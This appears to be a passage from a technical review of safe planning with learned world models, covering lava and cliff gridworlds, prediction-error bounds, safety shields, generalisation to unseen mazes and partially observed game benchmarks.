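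An agent in a gridworld has no momentum, so predicting one step ahead is enough to keep it out of lava. Finding a way around the lava takes a longer horizon. Suppose an agent is in the top row of the lava world, right beside the lava, and scores each plan by how many moves would remain to the goal if there were no lava. In the training layout, the detour scores better than standing still only if the plan is at least three moves long. When the bridge moves down by one cell, the plan must be at least five moves long. An agent with a four-step horizon could therefore cope with the training layout but get stuck in the new one. This would be a timeout rather than a catastrophe, because the agent would never touch the lava.

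In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured the same weakness on simulated robot-arm tasks, where the risk was failing the task rather than meeting a lethal hazard. Their planner predicted five steps ahead. When they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which made every prediction exact, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so better predictions would hardly have helped. The planner scores actions as if every good one brings the arm closer to the target, but sometimes the gripper has to move away first, just as an agent must move away from its goal to get around a hazard.

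For distant goals, planning with a five-step horizon and fresh observations succeeded in 30% of episodes. Extending the horizon to the goal raised this to 47%, and giving the planner nearby intermediate targets from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%. An agent in an unfamiliar place would not normally have these targets.

### A distance that ignores the cliff

Perfect predictions also fail to protect an agent if its score counts a fall as progress. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, tested this on a 6 by 6 grid with seven cliff cells. The agent saw the whole grid as a small image and could not move after a fall. Each world model learned from 50,000 random moves, including falls, but no label marked the cliff as dangerous. Hu describes only one cliff layout, so the experiment does not test hazards in new positions.

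For the hardest test, Hu used every pair of start and goal whose direct route crosses the cliff. The agent looked one step ahead and chose the action whose predicted latent state was nearest to the goal's latent state. The methods in the table differ in how they learn latent states and measure the distance between them.

| Method | Reached the goal | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0% | 64% |
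| VICReg | 0% | 32% |
| Target network | 2% | 48% |
| Sense | 87% | 0% |

LeWorldModel gives the cell beyond the edge a latent state close to that of the cell before it. The shortest way to the goal in latent space therefore leads over the cliff. Sense, Hu's own method, uses a distance that depends on direction:

d(x → y) = Σᵢ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)

Training makes the distance from one state to another small if the second often comes later in the same run. No run returns from a fall, so the distance back remains large. For example, if the latent state is (3, 3) at the edge and (3, 0) after a fall, the distance from the edge to the fall is 0, while the distance back is 3. The planner adds the distances in both directions, so it treats a fallen agent as far from any goal even though no one has labelled falls as bad.

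Looking only one step ahead makes the test unusually hard. With a three-step search and a goal three steps away, LeWorldModel succeeded in every cliff trial. But when the goal was 40 steps away, the same search failed in 42% of trials even with exact predictions, while Sense failed in about 1%. A search over a few steps can therefore succeed despite a poor measure of distance when the goal is close.

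An explicit penalty for predicted falls might also have kept the other agents off the cliff, but Hu did not give them one. Sense also has limits. It learned about the cliff from falls in its training data. Its distance measure reflects whether the agent can return, so it may miss harm that leaves the agent free to move, such as a collision it can back away from. In a pole-balancing task, Sense still failed in 33% of trials with the most distant goals.

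### How prediction errors accumulate

When a world model predicts one step at a time, an early error affects every later prediction. If each step has a 98% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that ten steps in a row are correct is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. For fifty steps, it is about 36%.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. A wrong prediction can give the model an input unlike anything in its training data, which makes further errors more likely. Errors can also cluster in rare but decisive situations, such as pushes in Sokoban.

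Developers can prepare a model for this by training it on its own predictions. In the robot-arm experiments, Alrasheed and colleagues found that training over five steps instead of one increased the distance at which one model gave reliable guidance from five steps to ten. Training over twenty steps brought no further gain, and a model built on a different image encoder did not improve.

New observations also remove accumulated error, but they may come too late. The gridworld agent needs only one correct prediction at the edge of the lava, while the vehicle moving at 10 m/s has to predict the collision at least 1.5 seconds in advance. If it predicts only one step ahead, it can no longer stop by the time it detects the wall.

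The simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002) bounds how far such errors can distort the predicted return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses its tightest form. The lemma assumes a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent observes the true state. The model's rewards are correct and lie between 0 and 1; only its transition probabilities can be wrong. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor and 0 ≤ γ < 1. The effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), is also the largest possible return.

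Finally, δ is the largest error in any single transition. For the state and action where the model is worst, it is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. Then, for every policy π,

|J_true(π) − J_model(π)| ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

where J(π) is the expected discounted return of π.

| γ | Effective horizon and largest possible return | Largest gap if δ = 2% | Largest gap if δ = 100% |
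|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 66 | 99 |

An error of 2% matters little over a short horizon, but over a long one it can account for two thirds of the possible return. The last column applies more often than it may seem, because a model that is certain one cell is floor when it is lava has a δ of 100%, however well it predicts everything else. Experiments normally report average accuracy, which puts no useful limit on δ. The lemma is therefore of little use for hazards that are missing from the training data.

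### Why planning favours the model's mistakes

The lemma applies to each policy separately, but a planner compares many options and picks the one with the best prediction, which favours options that the model overrates. Suppose 300 candidate plans cut through lava, and the model has an independent 2% chance of missing the lava in each. The chance that at least one of them looks safe is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%. If that plan also looks faster than every safe route, the planner will almost certainly choose to cross the lava. In practice, similar plans share errors, so the exact figure will differ, but searching more plans makes it more likely that a dangerous one looks both safe and fast.

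*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured how often a planner's final plan failed on problems the planner had solved at some point during its search. It tested published world models that predict latent states, using the cross-entropy method and MPPI, a related planner that averages the sampled plans with more weight on the better ones. In three settings, the final plan failed on 52%, 16% and 7% of these problems. Forcing the actions back into their permitted range changed the rates to 37%, 16% and 1%. These rates count failures to solve the problem, so they do not show how often the final plan would be harmful.

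*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy is better than another in reality but worse according to the model. The paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a rich set of policies, such as all those that pick actions with adjustable probabilities. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies in their true order, and cases where every policy is equally good in reality or according to the model. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies does not prevent exploitation.

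One example from the proofs resembles a hazard. The agent earns 1 point per step in a safe state and nothing in a trap, which it can't leave. Action A always keeps the agent safe and action B drops it into the trap with probability δ, but the model swaps the effects of the two actions. With δ at 2% and an effective horizon of 10, the model predicts a return of 10 for always choosing B, but the true return is about 8.5. After 35 steps, about half of the agents that use the model to choose their actions will be in the trap.

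Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. It calls a model ε-exploitable if reality favours one policy by more than ε while the model favours the other by more than ε. This cannot happen if the effective horizon is at most

H(ε, δ) = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

A simpler rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ). With ε = 1 and a model error of δ = 2%, the exact formula gives a maximum horizon of about 8. Reducing the error to 0.5% raises the maximum to about 15, so doubling the safe horizon requires cutting the error to roughly a quarter.

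Under this guarantee, a planner within the "safe horizon" could still choose a quick death over a quick success. Rewards in the lava world span 100 points, so ε = 1 stands for 100 points, more than the 95 points between those two outcomes. A stricter tolerance requires a shorter horizon or a better model, but the stopping distance sets a minimum horizon. If the tolerance requires a horizon below that minimum, the agent has to slow down or obtain a better model. Another partial remedy, which Gammelli and colleagues describe, is to average each plan's score over several models that fit the data, so that one model's mistake counts for less.

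### Shields and what they must know

A shield is a safety filter that guarantees the agent never takes an unsafe action, however bad the learned policy is, as long as the shield's assumptions hold. But a simple shield can leave the agent stuck. If the shield can only respond to danger by stopping the agent, an agent whose learned route runs into a wall will stand in front of the wall forever.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, use prediction to avoid this. Dyna-Q is an agent that learns from real moves and from moves that it simulates with a learned model. It stores an estimate of the return for each action in each state. The shield works as follows:

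1. Check whether the learned policy stays safe for the next N steps. If it does, follow it.
2. Otherwise, copy the stored estimates for all states within reach.
3. Simulate moves with the learned model, replace each unsafe one with a safe action, and update the copy with the results.
4. Choose an action from the updated copy, and replace it if it is unsafe.

The copy comes to favour routes that remain open when the shield blocks unsafe moves, and the agent needs no retraining. Jin and colleagues tested the method on small gridworlds in which hitting an obstacle carried a 50-point penalty and counted as a safety violation. The agent trained on one layout and then met new obstacles across its usual route. In a second test, a gate that was open in training stayed closed until the third time step. The table gives the number of steps to the goal as a multiple of the minimum, averaged over several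 starting cells.

| Agent | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | Collides | Collides |
| No shield, retrained on the new layout | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Shield that only stops | Never arrives | 1.00 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Never arrives | 1.07 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Looking one step further ahead replaced a permanent loop with a nearly optimal route. The shield that only stops did best at the gate because waiting happened to be the right choice. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would have been better. With new obstacles, lengthening the horizon from N = 1 to N = 2 increased computation time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step.

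These results measure progress more than safety, because the lack of collisions follows from the information given to the shield. Jin and colleagues supply it with a model of which moves are possible, the set of safe states and a fallback controller that can always keep the agent safe. The agent observes only its own coordinates, so only the shield has information about the new obstacles. The method is guaranteed to find the best route only if the agent can observe the whole environment, the obstacles stay still, the learned model is complete and N is large enough. Moving obstacles make prediction much harder. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in the study's grids.

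Model predictive shielding handles continuous motion by checking that each action leaves the agent in a recoverable state. A state is recoverable if a backup policy, such as full braking, would bring the agent safely to rest. Before each action, the shield simulates the action and then the backup policy. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s needs 15 metres to stop. If a wall is 16 metres away, the shield lets the vehicle continue for another metre. At 15 metres, the shield takes over and brakes.

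Braking keeps the vehicle safe but does not get it around the wall. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a planner that searches for a better way out. It considers only plans in which every state is recoverable, and among these it maximises

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

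The terms with R are the rewards within the horizon of n steps, and Q is the learned estimate of the return beyond it. Q lets a short plan account for distant rewards, although it can mislead the planner early in training. If the planner finds no acceptable plan, the shield falls back on braking.

Banerjee and colleagues compared the two shields, with n = 5, in simulated navigation among moving obstacles, such as rotating walls with a small gap. The dynamic shield intervened about 21 times per episode and the ordinary one about 90 times, averaged over the eight results they list, though their text gives 24.7 and 124.1. In one of the hardest tasks, the average return was 13.0 with the dynamic shield and −0.9 with the ordinary one, which kept pushing the agent back from the first gap. Three methods without a shield, which try to reduce violations during learning, never achieved a positive average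 return in these tasks, and some averaged more than ten violations per episode. The agents stayed in the tasks they trained in, so the comparison does not test unseen layouts.

The guarantee requires an exact, deterministic model of how the agent and the obstacles move, complete information about the current state, and a backup policy that works from the starting position. Planning each intervention also took about 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code. In that time, the vehicle in the braking example would travel 4 metres, raising its stopping distance from 15 to 19 metres.

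## Does planning help in layouts the agent has never seen?

A planning agent can cope with a wall or a lava cell in a new place only if its world model still predicts correctly there and its score still ranks those predictions correctly. Experiments can show whether planning gives it an advantage over an agent that has only learned a policy. The experiments below use clean sensors, so failures come from what the agent learned or how it chose its actions. In most, the obstacles block the agent but don't harm it.

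### Model-free agents and delayed hazards

In Kenton and colleagues' lava grids, a standard model-free agent still died on some new layouts after training on 1,000 others. Two additions reduced these deaths. The first was an ensemble of nine networks, trained separately from different random starting weights. Each network estimates the return of every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest average estimate. In one unseen layout, a single network would have sent the agent left into the lava, but the average of all nine did not. The second was the safety filter mentioned earlier, a classifier trained on every move the agent made in training and whether that move ended in lava. If the classifier rejects the agent's preferred action, the agent tries its next choice, and the episode ends if every action is rejected.

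Kenton and colleagues then tested agents in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. They removed every obstacle except lava and trained on 10 to 200 levels. Ensembles of five agents died about as often as a single agent, except with 10 training levels, where they died slightly less often. They did not include the classifier in this test.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the timing of the hazard explains the difference. In the gridworld, the agent enters the lava immediately after the fatal action, whereas in CoinRun it jumps and lands in the lava a few steps later, unable to save itself in mid-air. A filter that only recognises the last step before a death would intervene too late. This explanation fits their other results, in which disagreement among the five agents helped predict a death one step ahead but helped less over ten steps. However, the two games also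 differ in their images, physics and learning algorithms, so the delay may not be the only cause.

A planner should have an advantage here because it can simulate a whole jump before leaving the ground. None of these agents planned, so the experiment did not test this.

### Planning in unseen mazes

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a planner with five model-free methods in mazes none of them had seen. Each maze is a 4 by 4 grid surrounded by a wall, with half to three quarters of its cells free. The agent is a ball that can accelerate in any direction. It observes its own velocity and an image of the whole maze from above.

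The training data came from balls that started in random places and accelerated at random, without any rewards. Sobal and colleagues recorded a million steps and divided them among 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, so more mazes meant more variety but not more data. The model-free methods used the recordings to learn a policy. The planner, called PLDM, used them only to learn a world model that predicts latent states. It then searched for the actions with the lowest total distance to the goal:

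J(a₁, …, a_H) = ‖z_g − z₁‖ + … + ‖z_g − z_H‖

Here z_g is the latent state of the goal image, and z₁ to z_H are the predicted latent states.

In a single familiar maze, all six methods reached the goal in 97% to 100% of trials. In unseen mazes, only the planner succeeded reliably, even after training on just five layouts. Sobal and colleagues also counted the cells that differed between each test maze and the nearest training maze. Moving one wall to a free cell counts as two changes. As the count rose, every model-free method got worse, while the planner continued to do well. The samples were small, with 40 test mazes in the main comparison and 25 trials for each degree of difference.

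Part of the planner's success may come from the locality of its predictor, which has three layers that each combine neighbouring positions in a 26 by 26 latent grid. Judging by the layer sizes, a predicted position depends mainly on a patch about 29 pixels wide, less than half the width of the maze image. The predictor is close to local but not strictly so, because the network also normalises its values over the whole grid. Sobal and colleagues did not compare it with a less local predictor in these mazes.

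In a simpler world of two rooms joined by a door, however, the planner did worse than the model-free methods. With a fixed layout and three million steps of good data, it reached the goal in 79.6% of trials, compared with 86% to 100% for the model-free methods. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a world model gains less from skilful trajectories than a policy does, because it learns only what actions do and not which ones to choose. Planning was also about 100 times slower than one of the model-free methods, taking 13.4 seconds for a 200-step episode compared with 0.12 seconds.

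For safety, the biggest limitation is that the walls are harmless. Random motion produces plenty of collisions to learn from, but if the walls were lava, each collision would have been fatal. The score doesn't penalize contact either. It works because a wall stops the ball, so a plan that runs into one makes no progress.

The closest thing to a hazard in the study is a pursuer that chases the agent around the two rooms along the shortest path. Without further training, Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the score so that the planner maximised its distance from the pursuer. The planner escaped more often than HILP, the only model-free method that could attempt the task. A planner can therefore take on a new objective without relearning how the world works, if someone supplies a suitable score.

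*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) repeated the maze test on 10 by 10 grids, with 25 training layouts and 20 new ones. The table gives success rates by the length of the shortest route.

| Method | 5–8 cells | 9–12 cells | 13–16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM planner | 100% | 84% | 44% |
| PLDM planner with two levels | 100% | 95% | 83% |
| HIQL (model-free) | 88% | 73% | 48% |
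| GCIQL (model-free) | 85% | 40% | 33% |
| HILP (model-free) | 48% | 20% | 10% |

The ordinary planner was clearly ahead on short routes, but on the longest ones it did slightly worse than HIQL, a model-free method that splits a task into intermediate goals. The two-level planner regained the lead by using a coarser world model that predicts the result of a series of actions at once. It plans a rough route with that model, takes the first predicted state as an intermediate goal, and leaves the detailed movements to the ordinary planner. HIQL still reached 88% on short routes, so a model-free method can also generalise to new mazes to some extent.

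### When search adds little

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of DeepMind's MuZero agent, reached a less favourable conclusion. MuZero learns a world model, a policy and an estimate of future return. It simulates possible moves in a branching tree, and can use this search to improve its policy during training, to choose its moves, or both.

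Across eight tasks, most of the benefit came from planning during training. Hamrick and colleagues set the full agent's score at 100% and an untrained policy's at 0%. An agent that searched throughout training but followed its policy without searching at test time reached 90%. An agent that looked only one step ahead in training and did not search at test time reached 47%.

Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small version of Pac-Man with ghosts that move partly at random, and then tested them on new mazes. Searching with a learned model of the game improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but larger searches made scores fall sharply. Searching with the game's own simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but scores still levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the test task.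 They concluded that planning can make up for small differences between training and test but does not produce strong generalisation by itself.

Errors in predicting the next state can't be the only cause, since the problem remains with an exact simulator. MuZero also uses a learned policy to choose which moves to simulate and a learned estimate of future return to evaluate the state where each simulation ends. It learned both in the training mazes. In Sokoban, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the usual search with one that tried all five actions equally. Even with exact predictions, the agent then played much worse than it did without any search, because its estimates were poor for moves it seldom made.

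This helps to reconcile the two studies. Sobal's planner measures the distance to a picture of the goal, so it does not need an estimate of future return learned in old mazes. Its mazes are also small and contain nothing that moves by itself. MuZero must evaluate a position among ghosts in an unfamiliar maze, which is much harder from a few simulated moves. The studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

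Hamrick and colleagues also point out that search performs poorly if the policy and return estimates do not generalise, but if they do, the agent may not need a world model to generalise.

An agent can also perform well with an inaccurate world model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three types of agent on simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. None learned dynamics that accurately matched the real ones, though two of the three types often earned high rewards. For one of these, TD-MPC2, they removed the learned policy, reward and return estimates and planned with the learned dynamics alone. Performance fell sharply in two of the three tasks when the agent worked from images. High scores in familiar conditions are therefore weak evidence that a model is good enough for planning in unfamiliar ones.

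### Scoring predictions in a new place

A simple distance score like Sobal's can cause problems, depending on which predicted states the planner scores. Many planners predict H steps and execute only the first K before planning again, but they score only the predicted state after step H. Vesessook and Yang (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that this mismatch can make a usable world model look bad. Scoring the state after step K fixed the problem on two standard tasks. Adding up the distance over all the steps, as Sobal's planner does, largely fixed it on the wider set of tasks.

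Neither change was enough when the agent could not reach the goal by heading straight for it. In held-out two-room tasks with a distant door, the best planner of this type succeeded in 26.5% of trials. A system that received waypoints and used a local controller to reach them succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%. Retrieving the nearest recorded example also worked well, so the waypoints, rather than better prediction, may account for much of the gain.

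Latent distance fails here because it ignores walls, so a position just behind a wall can look close to the goal even when the route around is long. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* how planners get stuck in such places and keep returning to them. They added a penalty for plans that lead back to states the agent has already visited. In one set of long mazes, this raised the success rate from 44.7% to 100% without retraining the world model.

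A developer can also train a better measure of distance, but it has to work when the walls move. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) fitted a correction to the latent distance on one layout with a wall and a doorway. It then tested the correction on four new layouts, made by moving the wall and doorway, with four goals in each. In all 16 cases, the corrected distance was more accurate than the original for judging which of two positions had the shorter real route to the goal. The test did not measure how often an agent would reach the goal.

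A planner can fail because its search misses a good plan or because it scores that plan badly. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by taking tasks with a known solution and scoring that solution with the planner's own cost function. If the solution scores better than every plan the planner tried, the search missed it; otherwise, the scoring is at fault.

In a block-pushing task, 17 of 20 failures came from the search. In a set of robot-arm tasks called Metaworld, the problem was the scoring. When Jia and colleagues applied the distance measure to what really happened, it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but it scored only 0.54 on the model's predictions. Averaging the actions from 30 similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when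 the model chose among the demonstrations.

Jia and colleagues attribute both patterns to a model that predicts well near its training data and worse away from it. If so, scoring failures should become more common in new layouts, and more search would not fix them. Their experiments did not move any walls, so they did not test this prediction.

### Hazards that end the attempt

Distance scores are most dangerous when an action can go wrong by chance. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can cross thin ice in 10 time steps or walk around it in 20. Half the time, the ice breaks and the agent is stuck until the 50-step limit. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the detour is better.

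An ordinary latent planner may cross anyway. Its world model learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is between falling and crossing and resembles neither. Even if the model predicted the fall, the distance score might not reflect the danger, as in Hu's cliff world.

Chowdhury and colleagues changed three things. Their planner samples eight futures for each plan. It scores each future by the expected time to the goal, using a learned measure. Like Hu's, this measure depends on direction, so it puts a fallen agent far from the goal. Plans can also branch, so later actions depend on what the agent observes. The table gives average success rates on four tasks with irreversible hazards.

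| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| One predicted future, latent distance | 55.4% |
| Eight futures, latent distance | 61.9% |
| One future, time to goal | 67.9% |
| Eight futures, time to goal | 88.9% |
| Eight futures, time to goal, branching | 91.4% |

Without the hazards, a planner that used a single predicted future and the time-to-goal score solved at least 99.5% of these tasks, so the hazards account for most of the failures. Seeing the danger and penalising it each helped a little, and doing both helped a lot. Giving the single-future planner over 20 times as many candidate plans helped in only one of the four tasks.

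The method did worse when the safe route was hard to find. In a task where a block could fall into a pit, it succeeded in 13.5% of trials, while a planner that pushed the block straight across succeeded in 37.5%. The safe route starts by moving away from the goal, and the method could not plan far enough ahead to complete it. Success rates do not show whether the method lost fewer blocks. The test episodes were new but came from the same environments as the training data, so these results provide little evidence about relocated hazards.

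*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) comes closer to that case. The simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, arranges 8 or 10 hazard zones differently in each episode. A small robot must reach a series of goals, and Younger ended the episode at the first contact with a hazard. The robot senses the goals and hazards through simulated lidar, which reports how near they are in 16 directions.

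Younger's planner uses a world model trained on recordings that included violations. It starts with a plan found by sampling and adjusts it repeatedly, applying a learned safety limit at every predicted step. In the main comparison, it had fewer violations than standard planners that drew 128 times as many samples in the same computing time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without the sampled starting plan, it was much less safe. The experiment compared only planners, so it does not establish whether a model-free agent would hit more hazards.

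### Robots and displaced objects

Robot manipulation offers a similar test when objects are moved from their training positions. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) used six simulated pick-and-place tasks and moved both the target objects and the distractors at test time. Nothing in these tasks is lethal, and a failure means only that the robot did not finish.

Their system works in stages:

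1. A general-purpose vision-language model, which interprets images and text, looks at the scene and proposes a movement.
2. A video world model generates images of what would happen.
3. The vision-language model inspects these images and corrects the movement, for example by lifting the gripper over the rim of a basket.
4. The system tries several nearby variants in the world model and executes the best one.

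The world model trained only on the original layout. The table compares the system with others over 300 trials.

| Method | Success with displaced objects |
|---|---|
| π0.5, a policy that imitates demonstrations | 1.7% |
| SAILOR, which uses the same world model to improve an imitation policy's actions | 3.7% |
| Vision-language planner without a world model | 37.7% |
| World Action Planner | 82.0% |

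The imitation policy often reached for the place where the object used to be. Adding a world model to such a policy barely helped, because most of the actions it proposed were wrong. The vision-language planner could find the object in its new position, which accounts for a large part of the improvement. Predicting the results of its actions also more than doubled the planner's success rate.

Proposing good actions can matter more than predicting their outcomes perfectly. Zhang and colleagues gave a competing planner exact simulated outcomes, and it solved only 50% of these tasks with 16 candidates. World Action Planner solved 82% with six candidates, using a learned model to predict outcomes.

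On a real robot arm, the system placed cans in a basket in 65% of 40 trials, compared with 10% for the version without a world model. Before the trials, the team further trained the world model on ten failed attempts in the same setting, so the surroundings were not completely new.

### Language-model agents with a perfect simulator

An agent also has to know when to consult its world model and how to use the predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models the option of simulating an action before taking it. For the interactive tasks, the "world model" was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were exact.

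One of the four tasks was FrozenLake, a gridworld with holes the agent must avoid. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% with access to the simulator, although it used the simulator in only about 20% of episodes. The reported usage rates are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 episodes per model, so the gain is about eight episodes and may be partly luck. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in 66% of episodes, and its success rate fell from 61% to 45%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every episode and dropped from 70% to 66%.

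Averaged over all four tasks, six of the nine models did worse with the simulator than without it. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one or two percentage points. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before every action, average performance fell on every task.

The models tended to plan repeatedly without acting, or to misread the results. They also used the simulator mainly to confirm a guess rather than to compare alternatives, as a conventional planner does by design. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use the simulator better.

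### What has to carry over

Planning can transfer to a new layout because the same rules of movement apply there. Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument for a set of C tasks that share the same states, actions and transition rules but have different rewards. With K training episodes in total, a planner that knows each task's rewards can bring its shortfall from the best possible return down in proportion to 1/√K, however many tasks there are. A learner that imitates an expert has no such guarantee. In the worst case, its average shortfall is at least of the order of

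min( H, H · S · C / K )

where H is the number of steps in an episode and S is the number of states. Each recorded movement tells the planner something about every task, whereas each demonstration tells the imitator about only one.

The theorem is of little use for small problems. The planner's guarantee is better than the imitator's worst case only when the number of tasks exceeds roughly H⁴ · S · A / ε, where H is the number of steps, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and ε is the acceptable shortfall. With 10 steps, 16 states, 4 actions and ε = 1, that is about 640,000 tasks.

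The theorem covers a relocated wall only if the state includes the layout. A 4 by 4 maze in which each cell can be wall or floor has 65,536 possible layouts, before counting the agent's position. A model that had to learn each layout separately would gain nothing from the rules they share. Local models make it practical to reuse those rules because the same small neighbourhoods recur in many layouts.

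The planner's guarantee also depends on having a score for tasks it has never seen. If it has to learn the rewards of each task separately, it incurs the same penalty as the imitator. World Action Planner gets its score from a vision-language model that evaluates images, and Sobal's planner gets it from a picture of the goal. For hazards, the score must also account for harm in a new place, and a picture of the goal cannot show what is harmful there.

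Finally, the training data must contain the situations the agent will need to handle. Five mazes were enough for Sobal's planner because random motion in them produced most of the local situations that new mazes contain. Model-free agents may need far more layouts. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier gridworld experiments in which perfect generalisation took 10,000. A large number of steps does not guarantee that the data covers the necessary situations. When Sobal and colleagues removed every trajectory that passed through the door between the two rooms, but kept the total at three million steps, the planner's success rate fell from 79.6% to 34.4%. Four of the model-free methods did worse, at 8% to 26%. HILP still succeeded every time, apparently because distance in its latent space reflects the number of steps between two states, which let it connect the two rooms.

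## How much of the result depends on perfect sensing

The maze planners that did best on new layouts had a noise-free view of the whole maze from above. An agent with a poorer view may fail because of its sensors, its world model or its planner, and its success rate alone doesn't show which. In a simulator, researchers can find out by starting with perfect versions of all three and replacing them one at a time with the agent's own.

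| The agent runs with | What the drop from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| The true state, the true rules and an exact planner | (best possible result) |
| The true state, the true rules and its own planner | Limits of the planner |
| Partial observations, the true rules and its own planner | Loss from sensing |
| Partial observations, a learned model and its own planner | Errors in the model |

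### A comparison across nine games

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tests all of these set-ups except the second. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process.) In its method, Pinductor, a language model receives a description of the task and a few recorded episodes, ten in the gridworlds, and writes the world model as a program. The program specifies how an episode can start, what each action does, what the agent would observe in each state, and what reward it earns. Neither the language model nor the agent ever receives the true state.

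The agent stores its belief as a set of guesses about the true state, called particles. It uses ten of them in the gridworlds, where it sees only a 3 by 3 window. After each action, it updates them as follows:

1. Apply the action to every guess, using the program.
2. Predict what the agent would observe if each guess were right.
3. Give each guess a weight of exp(−d/0.2), where d measures the mismatch between the predicted and the actual observation.
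4. Draw a new set of guesses in proportion to the weights.

A guess that is wrong about one of the eight other cells in the window keeps about 13% of the weight of a perfect match, so one mismatch does not rule it out. The mismatches also show how well a program explains the recordings, and the language model uses them to revise the code. The planner then searches for actions that work well across the guesses.

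One of the games, Lava, is similar to the lava world. A wall of lava with a single gap crosses a 10 by 10 grid, and the wall and gap change position between episodes. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward, and reaching the goal sooner earns a higher reward. The table gives average rewards in all nine games. MineSweeper scores range from 0 (the worst achievable result) to 1 (the best).

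| Game | True state, exact planner | True rules, partial view | Learned model, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| Corners | 0.865 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Lava | 0.727 | 0.564 | 0.594 |
| Unlock | 0.780 | 0.748 | 0.357 |
| Four rooms | 0.639 | 0.379 | 0.433 |
| Block | 0.383 | 0.256 | 0.163 |
| MineSweeper, easy | 1.000 | 0.762 | 0.676 |
| MineSweeper, medium | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.146 |
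| MineSweeper, hard | 1.000 | 0.147 | 0.098 |

Imperfect sensing and the planner's limits both contribute to the drop from the first column of scores to the second. Both problems are severe on hard MineSweeper. The board hides ten mines among 64 cells, which allows about 150 billion layouts, while the agent tracks 80 guesses at the layout and looks one or two steps ahead. Knowing the rules perfectly helps little in these conditions, and the agent never won.

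The drop from the second column to the third measures errors in the model, but it can also be small because even the true rules gain little over chance. On hard MineSweeper, the drop is only 0.049. Random clicking scores 0.062 there and the true rules score just 0.085 more, so the learned model loses more than half of that gain.

In Unlock and Block, the learned model accounts for much more of the loss. Block is a puzzle in which a gripper rearranges stacks of blocks and sees only the stack beneath it. Six and colleagues checked every program against all 423,360 combinations of state and action. Episodes with an exactly correct program scored 0.257, against 0.259 for the true rules on the same puzzles. The rest scored zero, and their programs all wrongly predicted that moving left from the first column takes the gripper to the last. The recordings never showed what happens at the edge.

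### Why a learned model can beat the true one

On Lava, the learned model scored 0.594 and the true rules 0.564. The difference could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval around the learned model's score is about ±0.10. The true rules also don't guarantee the best actions, since the state is hidden and the planner is approximate, and a wrong model can happen to lead the planner to good actions.

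The planner's settings may also have differed. The planner can give extra credit to actions that reduce uncertainty. Six and colleagues set this credit to 1 for Pinductor in the gridworlds and to 0 for POMDP Coder, an earlier method that learns from true states. They describe planning with the true rules as similar to POMDP Coder's planning.

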